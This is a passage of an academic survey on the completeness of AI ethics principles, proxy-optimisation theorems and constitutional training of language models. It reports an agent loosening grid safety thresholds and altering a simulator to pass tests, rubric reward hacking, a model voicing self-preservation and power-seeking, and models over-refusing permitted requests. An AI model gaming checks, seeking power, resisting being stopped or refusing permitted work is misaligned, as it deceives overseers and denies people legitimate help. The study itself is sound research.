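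Floridi and Cowls say that their five principles capture all 47 principles in the six documents. Broad headings make this easy. Beneficence, for example, covers both the Montreal Declaration's goal of well-being for all sentient creatures and the IEEE document's goal of human well-being, so the five headings do not show whether animals matter. The sorting also depends on judgement. Floridi and Cowls attribute all five principles to the European Commission's expert group on AI, but Cortese and colleagues find only four in its April 2019 guidelines, with beneficence missing.

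Larger comparisons show how much the lists differ. A 2019 review of 84 AI guidelines sorted their values into 11 groups, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, while sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in only 6. Michele Loi and colleagues compared 20 codes in 2020 and, as Adams reports, wanted to add control, transparency and accountability to the four biomedical principles. The number of principles that seem to be missing therefore depends partly on how finely one divides them.

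Agreement would be better evidence that a list is complete if the documents were independent. Suppose each has an 80% chance of omitting a certain duty. If they are written independently, all six will omit it about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and 84 documents will almost never all omit it. If they all copy one list, the chance that all of them omit it is 80%, however many there are. Real guidelines fall between these cases. The European expert group, of which Floridi was a member, largely adopted the AI4People framework, and its guidelines influenced those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Outside government, *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* repeats the case for explicability in nearly the same words.

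A shared background can have the same effect as copying. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the six documents they used came from Western liberal democracies or initiatives with global scope, and that other regions, notably China, could improve the framework. Organisations that need many people to approve a document also have a reason to leave out whatever their members dispute, so a duty may rarely appear because it is controversial rather than unimportant.

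Principles that few documents list are more useful for finding omissions than common ones. Of the six documents, only the one from the European Group on Ethics mentioned solidarity, meaning the protection of systems of mutual help such as social insurance. A health insurer whose principle set lacked solidarity could use AI to predict each customer's illnesses and set prices to match. It could explain every price, keep the data private and charge people with equal risks the same amount, yet the people most likely to fall ill could no longer afford insurance.

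## A theorem on optimising an incomplete list of values

If an insurer leaves solidarity out of its software's values, the harm depends partly on how strongly the software optimises the others. Setting prices once from a rough table would hurt fewer people than continually adjusting them to each customer's predicted illnesses. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete list of values eventually makes people worse off. They illustrate the danger with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

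### The model

People in the model care about *L* attributes of the world, and a state *s* records how much there is of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make these assumptions:

- True value, *U*(*s*), is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better if the rest stays the same.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound, *b*ᵢ.
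- The machine's objective, called the proxy, depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. It is continuous and strictly increasing in those it mentions.
- The machine changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and the proxy approaches its highest feasible value or grows without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. In their calculation, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose.

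### An objective that helps at first

An invented example with two attributes shows why. A care robot has ten hours a day to divide between physical care (*x* hours) and keeping residents company (*y* hours), so *x* + *y* = 10. True value is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The robot's objective includes only *x*. The robot starts with two hours of care and eight of company.

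| Care (*x*) | Company (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The residents have too little care at first, so the robot improves their lives by moving hours from company to care. After (5, 5), each hour it moves harms them more than it helps them, but the objective keeps rising at the same rate. Beyond (8, 2) they are worse off than at the start, and the harm from losing the last hour of company is greater than the benefit of all the earlier changes. A designer who tested the robot only as far as (5, 5) would have had no reason to suspect that the list was incomplete.

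### Why the machine gives up what the list leaves out

The paper's first theorem is that if the state converges under any such proxy, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lower bound. If the machine stopped while some unmentioned attribute was still above its bound, lowering that attribute a little would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. The machine could use them to raise a mentioned attribute, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

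This isn't always bad. If true value were 2*x* + *y*, giving up all company for care would be the best thing the robot could do. The second theorem therefore adds a condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u*-costly if it is bound to bring true value down to *u* or below in the long run. (If the proxy only keeps returning towards its maximum without settling there, true value need only keep returning to such levels.) They prove that these two statements are equivalent:

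- For every number *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact.
- For every *u*, every proxy of the kind described and every attribute *k* that it leaves out, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly if *b*ₖ < *B*.

Compact here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than *u*. Compactness ensures that one of the states at least as good as *u* has the highest proxy value among them. But if *k*'s lower bound is low enough, the machine can raise the proxy further from that state by lowering *k*. Any state with a proxy value above that maximum must be worse than *u*, so the machine ends up in a state worse than *u*.

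The condition holds, for example, if *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, *C* rises at no less than some fixed positive rate, and each attribute's sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows. An attribute's sensitivity is the true value added by a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses.

The care robot illustrates the first theorem but not the second, because its true value cannot fall below zero. Replacing √*x* + √*y* with −*e*⁻ˣ − *e*⁻ʸ and letting *y* go negative satisfies the second theorem's condition. True value then starts at −0.14 and ends at about −148 if the lower bound on *y* is −5, or about −22,000 if the bound is −10.

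In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that the second theorem applies only if the lower bound is low enough. A higher bound can limit the loss or even leave people better off. If the care robot had started with one hour of care, four of company and five idle, true value would have risen from 3 to 3.16 by the time the robot reached (10, 0). Neth also thinks compactness excludes too much, since it rules out any true value with a worst possible level.

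He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some unmentioned attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. By the first theorem, any optimisation that converges then ends in a state worse than the starting one. The robot that starts at (2, 8) meets this condition because no day without company is worth more than 3.16. This condition seems to explain ordinary failures better, since they can be serious without being unlimited.

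Both theorems also assume that attributes compete. Economists have studied such competition since at least 1991, when Holmström and Milgrom showed that people paid for measurable tasks neglect the others. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their result to AI. But *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out that economic models also allow for tasks that help each other. If residents accept care much more readily from a robot that has spent time with them, a robot that maximises care has a reason to keep them company, and the first theorem does not apply.

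### Training on a checklist

Language models provide some experimental evidence. Developers now train them with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer. A judge, usually another model, marks which criteria an answer meets, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after rubric-based training. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original model when they compared the answers without it. The trained model had learned to cover the points in the rubric, while qualities that the rubric left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness, had declined.

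The first theorem would lead one to expect this, although the experiment doesn't show that the decline would continue to some minimum. The judges were also AI models, whose preferences may differ from people's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) cites earlier work on learned reward models in which true reward rose, peaked and then declined during training, as the value of the robot's day did. Its remedy is to score a random selection of the criteria at each step. This may make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot reward a quality that is not on the checklist.

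### A complete list with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a complete list may not be enough. They consider objectives that include every attribute and rise with each of them, but trade them off at different rates than people do. When the feasible states are bounded, optimising some such objective will drive true value to *η* or below if and only if true value is that low somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling.

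For the care robot, the frontier consists of all the ways to fill ten hours, and the worst of them has a value of 3.16. Maximising 2*x* + *y* leads to this worst allocation. The objective includes company, but an hour of care always counts for twice as much, so the robot still moves every hour to care, as it would if the designers had forgotten company.

Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist and don't address how likely training is to produce one. Their result still shows a limit to what designers can gain by adding the missing value. The robot's designers would also have to make each hour of company count for more as the hours became fewer.

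### Leaving everything else alone

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to make the machine keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. If the proxy also assigns the mentioned attributes exactly the value people would give them with the others held at that level, it equals true value in every state the machine can reach, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value.

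A drawback is that the machine may have little left to do. The robot that starts at (2, 8) cannot add any care without reducing company, so it must leave things as they are. The robot that was idle for half the day could raise care to six hours while keeping company at four, which would increase true value from 3 to 4.45. A machine whose objective mentions more attributes could also trade them against each other.

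It is also hard to hold something constant if nobody has listed it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this difficulty and mention attempts to limit overall change to the world. A care robot that changed as little as possible might well preserve the residents' privacy without having any concept of it, but it would also leave existing problems in the home uncorrected.

### Changing the objective in time

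The other remedy is to let people replace the objective, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, because between two updates the machine could destroy a vast amount of something the proxy objective omits for a tiny gain in that objective. If people have to plan for the worst case, their only option is to switch the machine off immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces unmentioned attributes only as far as its gains require. They also keep the compactness condition and assume that *U* is concave and *C* convex, both with continuous second derivatives. Small improvements in the proxy are then real improvements if two further conditions hold:

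- The proxy mentions the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities at the moment, and values them as people do while the others stay at their present levels. The guarantee runs out when the top *J* + 1 attributes are equally sensitive.
- The machine does not go too far between updates. If it moves at a speed below *ε* and the updates are *δ* apart, every state within a distance *εδ* must lie in the region where the guarantee holds.

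At (2, 8), the sensitivity of care is 0.35 and that of company is 0.18, so an objective that includes only care is the right one. Suppose that each week the robot moves one more hour a day from company to care. A manager who reviews its work weekly can stop it after three weeks at (5, 5), where the two sensitivities are equal. If she first checks its work after seven weeks, she finds it at (9, 1), with the residents worse off than at the start. She could bring it back to (5, 5) by telling it to maximise company for the next four weeks, but no new objective could undo the death of a lonely resident in the meantime.

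The update must therefore come before the damage is irreversible, and that deadline depends on the robot's speed as well as the manager's diligence. If the robot worked ten times as fast, it would pass the break-even point at (8, 2) in just over four days.

The manager also has to notice the loss, but if her reports cover only hours of care, they will look better every week. Neth objects that choosing the right proxy requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, though they use proxies because they can't measure everything. In the model, people know the full list, and their only difficulty is giving it to the machine. The remedy helps much less with a duty nobody has thought of. A panel that accepted slavery, like the one imagined in the section on GenEth, could review a machine's work every hour and see nothing to correct.

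Neth suggests the less demanding policy of stopping when things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires only an overall sense of whether life is improving. But the harm may appear late, and life may get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, the policy also requires the machine to let people stop it.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the machine holds everything else constant and each new proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best feasible state. This result requires the demanding assumptions of both remedies.

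Some developers already revise their lists during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that changes a rubric's criteria in response to errors in the model's answers while preserving what the rubric was originally meant to require. This method could fix a badly worded criterion, but it is less likely to add a value that the rubric's writers never considered.

### Ranking a few given actions

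MedEthEx does not optimise anything in this open-ended way. It compares two actions that somebody has given it, so the most harm it can do in one case is to recommend the worse of the two. The care robot shows how much this matters. Suppose it still counts only care, but has to choose from a menu:

| Options offered | Robot's choice | True value of the choice | Best value on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
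| (3, 7) or (4, 6) | (4, 6) | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| (6, 4) or (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 4.00 | 4.45 |
| Every division of ten hours | (10, 0) | 3.16 | 4.47 |

The same omission does the most harm when the available options include the most extreme ones. A system that searches thousands of possible plans for the one with the best duty profile is therefore closer to the case the theorem describes than MedEthEx is, even if its last step is only to rank those plans.

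Repeated choices can have a similar effect. The Andersons' eldercare robot ranks just six actions, but it does so all day. Privacy is not on its list of duties, so each decision to notify an overseer could slightly reduce a patient's privacy, and the robot does not count that loss. After several months she might have no privacy left. Limited scores provide some protection, because if a duty's score cannot exceed +2, the robot gains nothing under that duty by going further. The theorem's proxy, by contrast, always increases with more of what it measures.

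Having few options does not make an agent safe if one of them is disastrous. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent sets two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The agent values the first three outcomes correctly but values the crash at 1, so it causes the crash. When people regard no outcome as perfect, an error about a single outcome can be enough to cause the worst one.

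At the other extreme, some agents can bring about almost anything. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that such agents tend to cause catastrophes when they pursue a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. In their example, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the safety thresholds because most outages are protective shutdowns, and it alters the simulator to pass the tests. An agent acting at random would barely manage to change the software.

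They also prove a lower bound on the information designers would have to supply. This bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed as alternatives in case some cannot be achieved. If a capable agent could achieve any particular outcome only one time in a million, the multiplier is a million.

This result assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, but the groups' values are still independent. General duties don't fit this assumption, because a single rule, such as one against disabling safety devices, covers countless outcomes that otherwise have little in common. The bound is therefore a stronger objection to describing good outcomes one by one than to listing duties.

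Marklund and colleagues also find that pursuing a suitable imperfect objective can be better than acting without any information, if the agent's ability to optimise it is limited enough. They leave open whether continual updates could make a very capable agent safe.

### Limits instead of scores

Many of Ross's duties are not attributes that people want more of. A machine that maximised reparation could injure people to compensate them, and one that maximised the number of promises it kept could make thousands of pointless promises. Neth notes that true value can include concerns such as fairness and justice, but to fit the model, designers would have to restate reparation as an attribute where more is always better, such as the absence of unrepaired wrongs.

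Designers can also represent a duty as a side constraint, which rules out certain options however much good they would do. If the robot must give at least four hours of company and otherwise maximises care, it stops at (6, 4), where true value is 4.45. The designers still have to choose the minimum, and one hour would be too low, since the robot would then stop at (9, 1).

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the same difference in rubrics. The usual reward adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Suppose one critical criterion has a weight of 3 and six easy ones have a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets only the easy ones scores 6/9, twice as much as one that meets only the critical one. The alternative is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them, so easy criteria grouped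 with the critical one earn nothing without it.

A constraint protects only the values it covers. Suppose the residents also value time without the robot, and neither the objective nor the constraint covers this. The robot will fill that time with care, much as D'Alessandro's AI might sterilise people if its safety constraints forbade only killing. Baum and colleagues' hospital robot has this weakness because, from the options its principles permit, it picks the one with the greatest expected benefit. Arkin's governor has no objective to maximise, so it will not search for wrongful attacks to approve, even if a prohibition is missing.

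## Written constitutions for language models

Companies that make large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also write lists of principles for them, which developers often call constitutions. MedEthEx applies its learned rule every time it gives advice, but a language model can answer without using its constitution, because developers use the list mainly to produce training data. Training on this data changes how the model tends to answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed this method in 2022 and called it Constitutional AI.

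### From principles to training data

*Living constitutions* (2026) divides the method into two stages. In the first, the model criticises and revises its own answers using excerpts from the constitution, and the developers train it on the revised answers. In the second, they use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from a model that applies the constitution, rather than from people's ratings as in earlier methods.

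Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, break the second stage into steps:

1. The developers collect questions that may lead a model to answer badly.
2. A model writes two answers to each question.
3. A feedback model receives the question, both answers and one principle drawn at random from a list. It estimates how likely each answer is to be the better one by that principle.
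4. The developers train a preference model on these probabilities, so that it can score any answer to any question.
5. They train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Since each comparison uses only one principle, a principle has less influence in a longer list. Suppose a care home's chatbot can either tell a son what his mother said in confidence or decline to. Under each of nine principles about being helpful, the feedback model assigns a probability of 0.55 to telling him. Under a tenth, about privacy, it assigns 0.05. Over many such questions, the average is (9 × 0.55 + 0.05)/10 = 0.50, so the privacy principle only just offsets the other nine. With 57 principles about being helpful and the same one about privacy, the average is 0.54, and the training favours telling him.

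Anthropic's original method would have weakened the objection further. It kept the probabilities for harmlessness comparisons between 0.4 and 0.6 because this led to better and more robust behaviour. This would have raised the 0.05 to 0.4, and even with ten principles the average would have been 0.535.

A principle used in this way acts as a weight. No lexical order prevents other principles from outweighing it, and repeating an idea adds to its weight. The word "harmless" appears six times in an early constitution for Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which trained a model on principles from the public, merged duplicate ideas to avoid accidentally giving any of them extra weight.

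### What can fill a gap

The hypothetical reminder robot in the first section treated mornings with and without a promise identically because its scores did not record the promise. A language model would receive the conversation containing the promise, and it has learned from many texts in which people keep promises and resent broken ones. Even if its constitution mentioned only harm and benefit, it might well refuse to tell the son. A duty omitted from the constitution may therefore still influence the model's decisions, unlike a duty omitted from MedEthEx.

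Training on some principles can also affect behaviour that the training examples did not cover. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for language models on artificial texts that fitted a constitution. The texts contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), but the add-ons still made models better at resisting jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. This is good evidence that a model can apply principles to unfamiliar kinds of request, but weaker evidence about duties that a constitution leaves out, because resisting jailbreaks may follow from principles that this one contained.

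*The Specification Trap* (2025) is less hopeful about such training and argues that a model learns which revisions count as compliant, not what the constitution means. The jailbreak results suggest that models learn more than a set of approved answers. But the pattern a model learns can extend to new cases and still differ from the one the developers intended, and the difference may appear only in a case that nobody tested.

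Gap-filling also makes omissions harder to find. Anyone who reads MedEthEx's list can see that justice is missing and work out the consequences, but reading a constitution doesn't show what a model will do where no principle applies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that a model interprets a general principle in light of its training data, which may bias it towards the perspectives most common there. This bias can be hard to detect before people use the model.

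### One principle in nine wordings

Kundu and colleagues began with a gap in an existing constitution, whose principles for harmless answers reduced toxic language and advice on breaking the law but did much less about subtler faults. The researchers asked models what they would do if others might take away something essential to their survival. A typical answer from the model trained on that constitution suggested hiding it and "building up my own power".

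The researchers tried two fixes. The first was a set of specific principles, four for each of five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on having one's own identity. The second was a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", worded in nine ways that did not name any of the traits.

To compare the broad principle with the specific ones, Kundu and colleagues trained preference models with 175 billion parameters on the same questions and pairs of answers, so that only the principles differed. They then used nine sets of about 1,000 questions to test whether the models scored harmless answers above risky ones. For some traits, the broad principle worked almost as well as the specific ones. It did worst on insistence on an identity, where it favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.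 The researchers suggest that this trait is less obviously connected with the good of humanity. If so, a broad principle is least reliable at replacing the specific principles that are hardest to derive from it.

Model size also mattered. Preference models with 52 billion parameters or fewer were much worse at applying the broad principle to these traits. *Living constitutions* notes more generally that AI feedback can be only as good as the model that gives it.

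The researchers also trained assistants on the broad principle of doing what is best for humanity. An assistant trained on this principle alone performed best after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, then became evasive and told people to consult human experts instead of answering their questions. To prevent this, the researchers had to add a separate set of human judgements about helpfulness. The resulting assistant was as helpful as one trained with the existing constitution and nearly as harmless. A philosopher can derive a duty to help from a duty to do good, as Ross derived the duty not to lie from fidelity, but training on the broad principle alone did not keep the assistant helpful.

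Both assistants also acquired something like a rule that nobody had written. They declined to give an opinion when asked whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants. Neutrality may be a good policy for a chatbot, but here it came from the model's interpretation of what is good for humanity, and a different model might interpret that differently. Kundu and colleagues call this potentially a huge problem, because the interpretation will depend on culture and probably on language and era. Their tests of the five traits also measured only models' answers, and a model whose answers reject power might still seek it when it can act.

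### Principles from the public

The public experiment changed a whole list at once. A sample of American adults submitted 275 statements about how AI should behave and voted on them. The researchers sorted the voters into two groups by their pattern of votes, one of 708 people and one of 386. To measure agreement on a statement *s*, they multiplied the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

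The statements with the highest group-aware consensus (GAC) scores were kept until there were 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

The formula protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it can leave out popular ideas. Suppose everyone votes on a statement, and 95% of the first group and 70% of the second agree with it. About 86% of all voters support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is too low for inclusion. The constitution will therefore often omit a duty that one group cares about and another doubts, for the same reason that official guidelines tend to omit what their signatories dispute.

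About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and it included a principle favoring answers accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not specifically mention. It also contained a principle taken from Asimov's First Law. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data on helpfulness and the random seed.

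| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions correct | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems correct | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. People who talked to both models thus found one slightly more harmless and noticed no clear difference in helpfulness. (The paper's table of results labels the last measure "harmfulness", but its text treats it as harmlessness.)

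Some differences do seem to follow from the lists. On a test of whether answers rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the reduction was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model also refused more often to take sides on political questions, which fits the public's emphasis on impartiality.

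The lists were very different but produced similar models, which suggests that much of a model's behaviour comes from elsewhere, such as its original training data or the shared data on helpfulness. *Collective Constitutional AI* cannot show which principle caused which difference between the models, because the lists differed in dozens of places. For example, the reduction in disability bias may have come from the principle about accessibility or from the principles about objectivity. Removing the accessibility principle and training the model again could help settle this, but such experiments are expensive because each version of the list requires a new round of training.

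### Fifteen principles instead of 58

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose principles before training a model on them. They had a small language model apply each of 185 principles to 1,800 conversations, choosing between two answers in each conversation. Its choices matched people's preferences 57.8% of the time on average. Positive wording, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", raised the odds of a match by 27%.

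The team then tested a shorter version of Anthropic's early constitution. They looked for principles that tended to lead to the same choice of answers, dropped redundant ones, and kept 15 of the 58. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on the full list and another on the short list, using 11,230 conversations about harmful topics. Each copy then answered 300 new questions. For each of the 58 principles, a separate model judged whether the trained copy's answer or the original model's followed that principle better.

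| Principle | On the short list? | Win rate, full list | Win rate, short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Aggression | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Medical Advisory Caution | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal Assumptions | No | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Human Rights Respect | No | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Humanity First | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical Sensitivity | Yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | – | 45.5% | 45.9% |

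Removing a principle made little difference to how well the model followed it. Kyrychenko and colleagues give separate figures for the ten principles with the highest win rates and the ten with the lowest, and 11 of these 20 were not on the short list. The model trained on the short list did better than the model trained on the full list on six of the 11 and worse on five, by margins small enough to be due to chance. It did better on a test of jailbreaks, scoring 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on the full list and 0.45 for the original model.

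The method was designed to remove principles that others covered, so the short list may have lost few distinct ideas, just as Ross's five basic duties still support a duty to obey the law. The results therefore do not show that just any 43 principles are dispensable. Removing the only principle about privacy, for example, would be a harder test.

The table also shows that including a principle does not ensure that a model follows it. Ethical Sensitivity was on both lists, yet the judge preferred the original model's answers more than three quarters of the time. On average, both copies lost to the original model. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models do better with specific prohibitions than with abstract ideals, and most of the best-followed principles told the model what to avoid. But the principle with the lowest win rate was also worded negatively. Alternatively, training on conversations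 about harmful topics may have made the copies more cautious in general, which would help with medical advice and hurt with friendliness. The judge was a small model, and a better one might have ranked the answers differently.

Anthropic rewrote its constitution in January 2026, so neither this experiment nor the public one tested the current text.

### Where OpenAI's Model Spec runs out

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long document that combines general principles with specific rules and examples. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* because it was then the only detailed public specification.

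The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs, fewer than 3% of all possible pairs. They used language models to turn each pair into a request that puts the two values in conflict. In one request, a user who has to address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve the firm's IT costs. Writing the paragraph as asked conflicts with what is good for the business. Variations brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

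Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and each answer was then rated from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the ratings, using whichever value had the larger spread, and counted 1.5 or more as high. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so high disagreement means that at least two models' ratings were three or more points apart. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

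Zhang and colleagues then asked three language models to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. For 1,000 randomly chosen requests, a majority of judges faulted all five answers 1.1% of the time. This rose to 5.1% for requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, and to 9.7% in the group with the most disagreement. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that keeps them. The researchers read through examples and found several kinds of fault:

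- *Conflict.* A user asks for information that could serve either research or harm. Answering may break the rules on safety, but refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.
- *Vagueness.* A user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stresses fairness and another stresses the market, and the judges found that neither kept to "an objective point of view", though it is unclear what would.
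- *Too little detail.* A user in danger asks how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models refuse, but only some suggest safer ways to protect oneself. The judges rated every answer as compliant.

The last of these is closest to an omitted duty. If the list contained only rules about danger, a refusal with extra advice would score the same as one without it. The models that gave the advice must have learned to do so from something other than the standard the judges applied.

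The judges also disagreed with each other. Any two gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judges had all read the list's rule about accuracy, but one accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true, while another held that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

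Like GenEth's contradiction test, this method uses disagreement to find faults without anyone having to predict them, though it compares different models' responses to one case, while GenEth compares one ethicist's verdicts on two. It has a similar blind spot, since it misses any gap that all the models fill in the same way. Models trained on similar texts may well share a mistake, as an entire panel can.

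Models can also share habits that override a written rule. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, apparently out of concern for accuracy. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the Model Spec's rules about presenting any point of view. In one of the document's examples, the model is supposed to write a business plan for a tobacco company without moral objections. Because all the models refused, a search for disagreement among them would have missed the conflict, which was found by checking their responses against the text. Readers who think the refusal was right will conclude that the document should change rather than the models.

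### Principles read too strictly or too flexibly

The dispute about the science curriculum illustrates a problem that philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks affects every attempt to program ethics. His *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* presents it as a choice between three bad options. A machine that interprets its principles strictly will act in ways most people find wrong. A machine that may choose between interpretations can choose a terrible one. A machine that learns to interpret its principles from human behaviour will copy our failings, with results that are hard to predict.

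In Arvan's example of a strict interpretation, programmers who want to be safe take Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends to mean that a robot must never start using physical force on anyone. The robot then cannot drag a man off a bridge that is about to collapse. The programmers can add an exception for rescues, but Arvan, like the particularists, doubts that any list of exceptions could be complete, partly because people disagree about what should be on it. He borrows the phrase "computer manual model" from the philosopher Julia Annas, who used it to criticise the view of morality on which a complete set of rules and exceptions would tell us what to do.

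More freedom to interpret rules brings the opposite danger. Someone who watches an enemy drown can tell himself that he killed nobody and merely did not help. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer interprets the law against letting humans come to harm as a reason to enslave them for their own protection. Arvan argues that ruling out every interpretation that permits enslavement would be too strict a remedy, because temporarily enslaving everyone could be right if it were the only way to prevent a nuclear war that would wipe out humanity.

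This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument. A rule can be worth having even if it gives the wrong answer in some imaginable case. If a machine is much more likely to be mistaken about such an emergency than to be right, people may be safer with one that never enslaves anybody. D'Alessandro gives a similar reason for putting safety before morality. Arvan's point holds better for ordinary principles, such as honesty or respect, where exceptions are common and neither interpretation is catastrophic.

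Constitutional training combines all three of his options. The developers write down principles, and the model has some freedom to interpret them, which it has learned to do from human writing. A longer list of principles can settle particular disputes. For instance, OpenAI could add that an accurate curriculum must include all important theories. But the models would then have to decide which theories are important, and two judges could disagree about that as easily as they did about accuracy.

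Arvan also criticises GenEth's Ethical Turing Test, because a machine could agree with us 99% of the time and still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% were horrifying. The same criticism applies to average win rates and scores for constitutions. Suppose a missing principle matters in one conversation in 10,000, and its absence leads to a death each time. A 300-question test would have about a 3% chance of including any such conversation.

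His own proposal is to give machines the ability to imagine the past and future from different people's perspectives, and a motive to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community has negotiated. This range would remain partly vague and keep changing. Such a machine might handle exceptions better than one that follows a manual, but it would share its community's blind spots, just as GenEth would share those of a panel that accepted slavery.

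### Rules and judgement

Kundu and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, doubt that training with lots of specific rules will be very effective as language models become more sophisticated. They found that one broad principle discouraged several kinds of fault without anyone having to think of each one in advance.

Longer lists also create more possible conflicts. A list of *n* principles contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 15 principles form 105 pairs and 58 form 1,653. Many pairs will never conflict, but nobody can write a rule for every pair that might. *The Specification Trap* objects that a constitution asking a model to be both helpful and harmless has stated a conflict "as though stating it resolves it". When a helpful answer is dangerous and no rule determines which principle takes priority, the choice depends on the model's judgement.

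The main argument for explicit rules is that people can predict and check what follows from them. If a rule forbids a chatbot to reveal what residents say in confidence, a manager can read the transcripts and find violations. If the only principle is to do what is best for humanity, she first has to work out how the model applies it. Kundu and colleagues admit that their broad principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque model, and that a model trained on it may seem robustly harmless and then fail in unexpected ways. They also found that detailed constitutions give finer control over particular harms, and conclude that both kinds of principle are useful.

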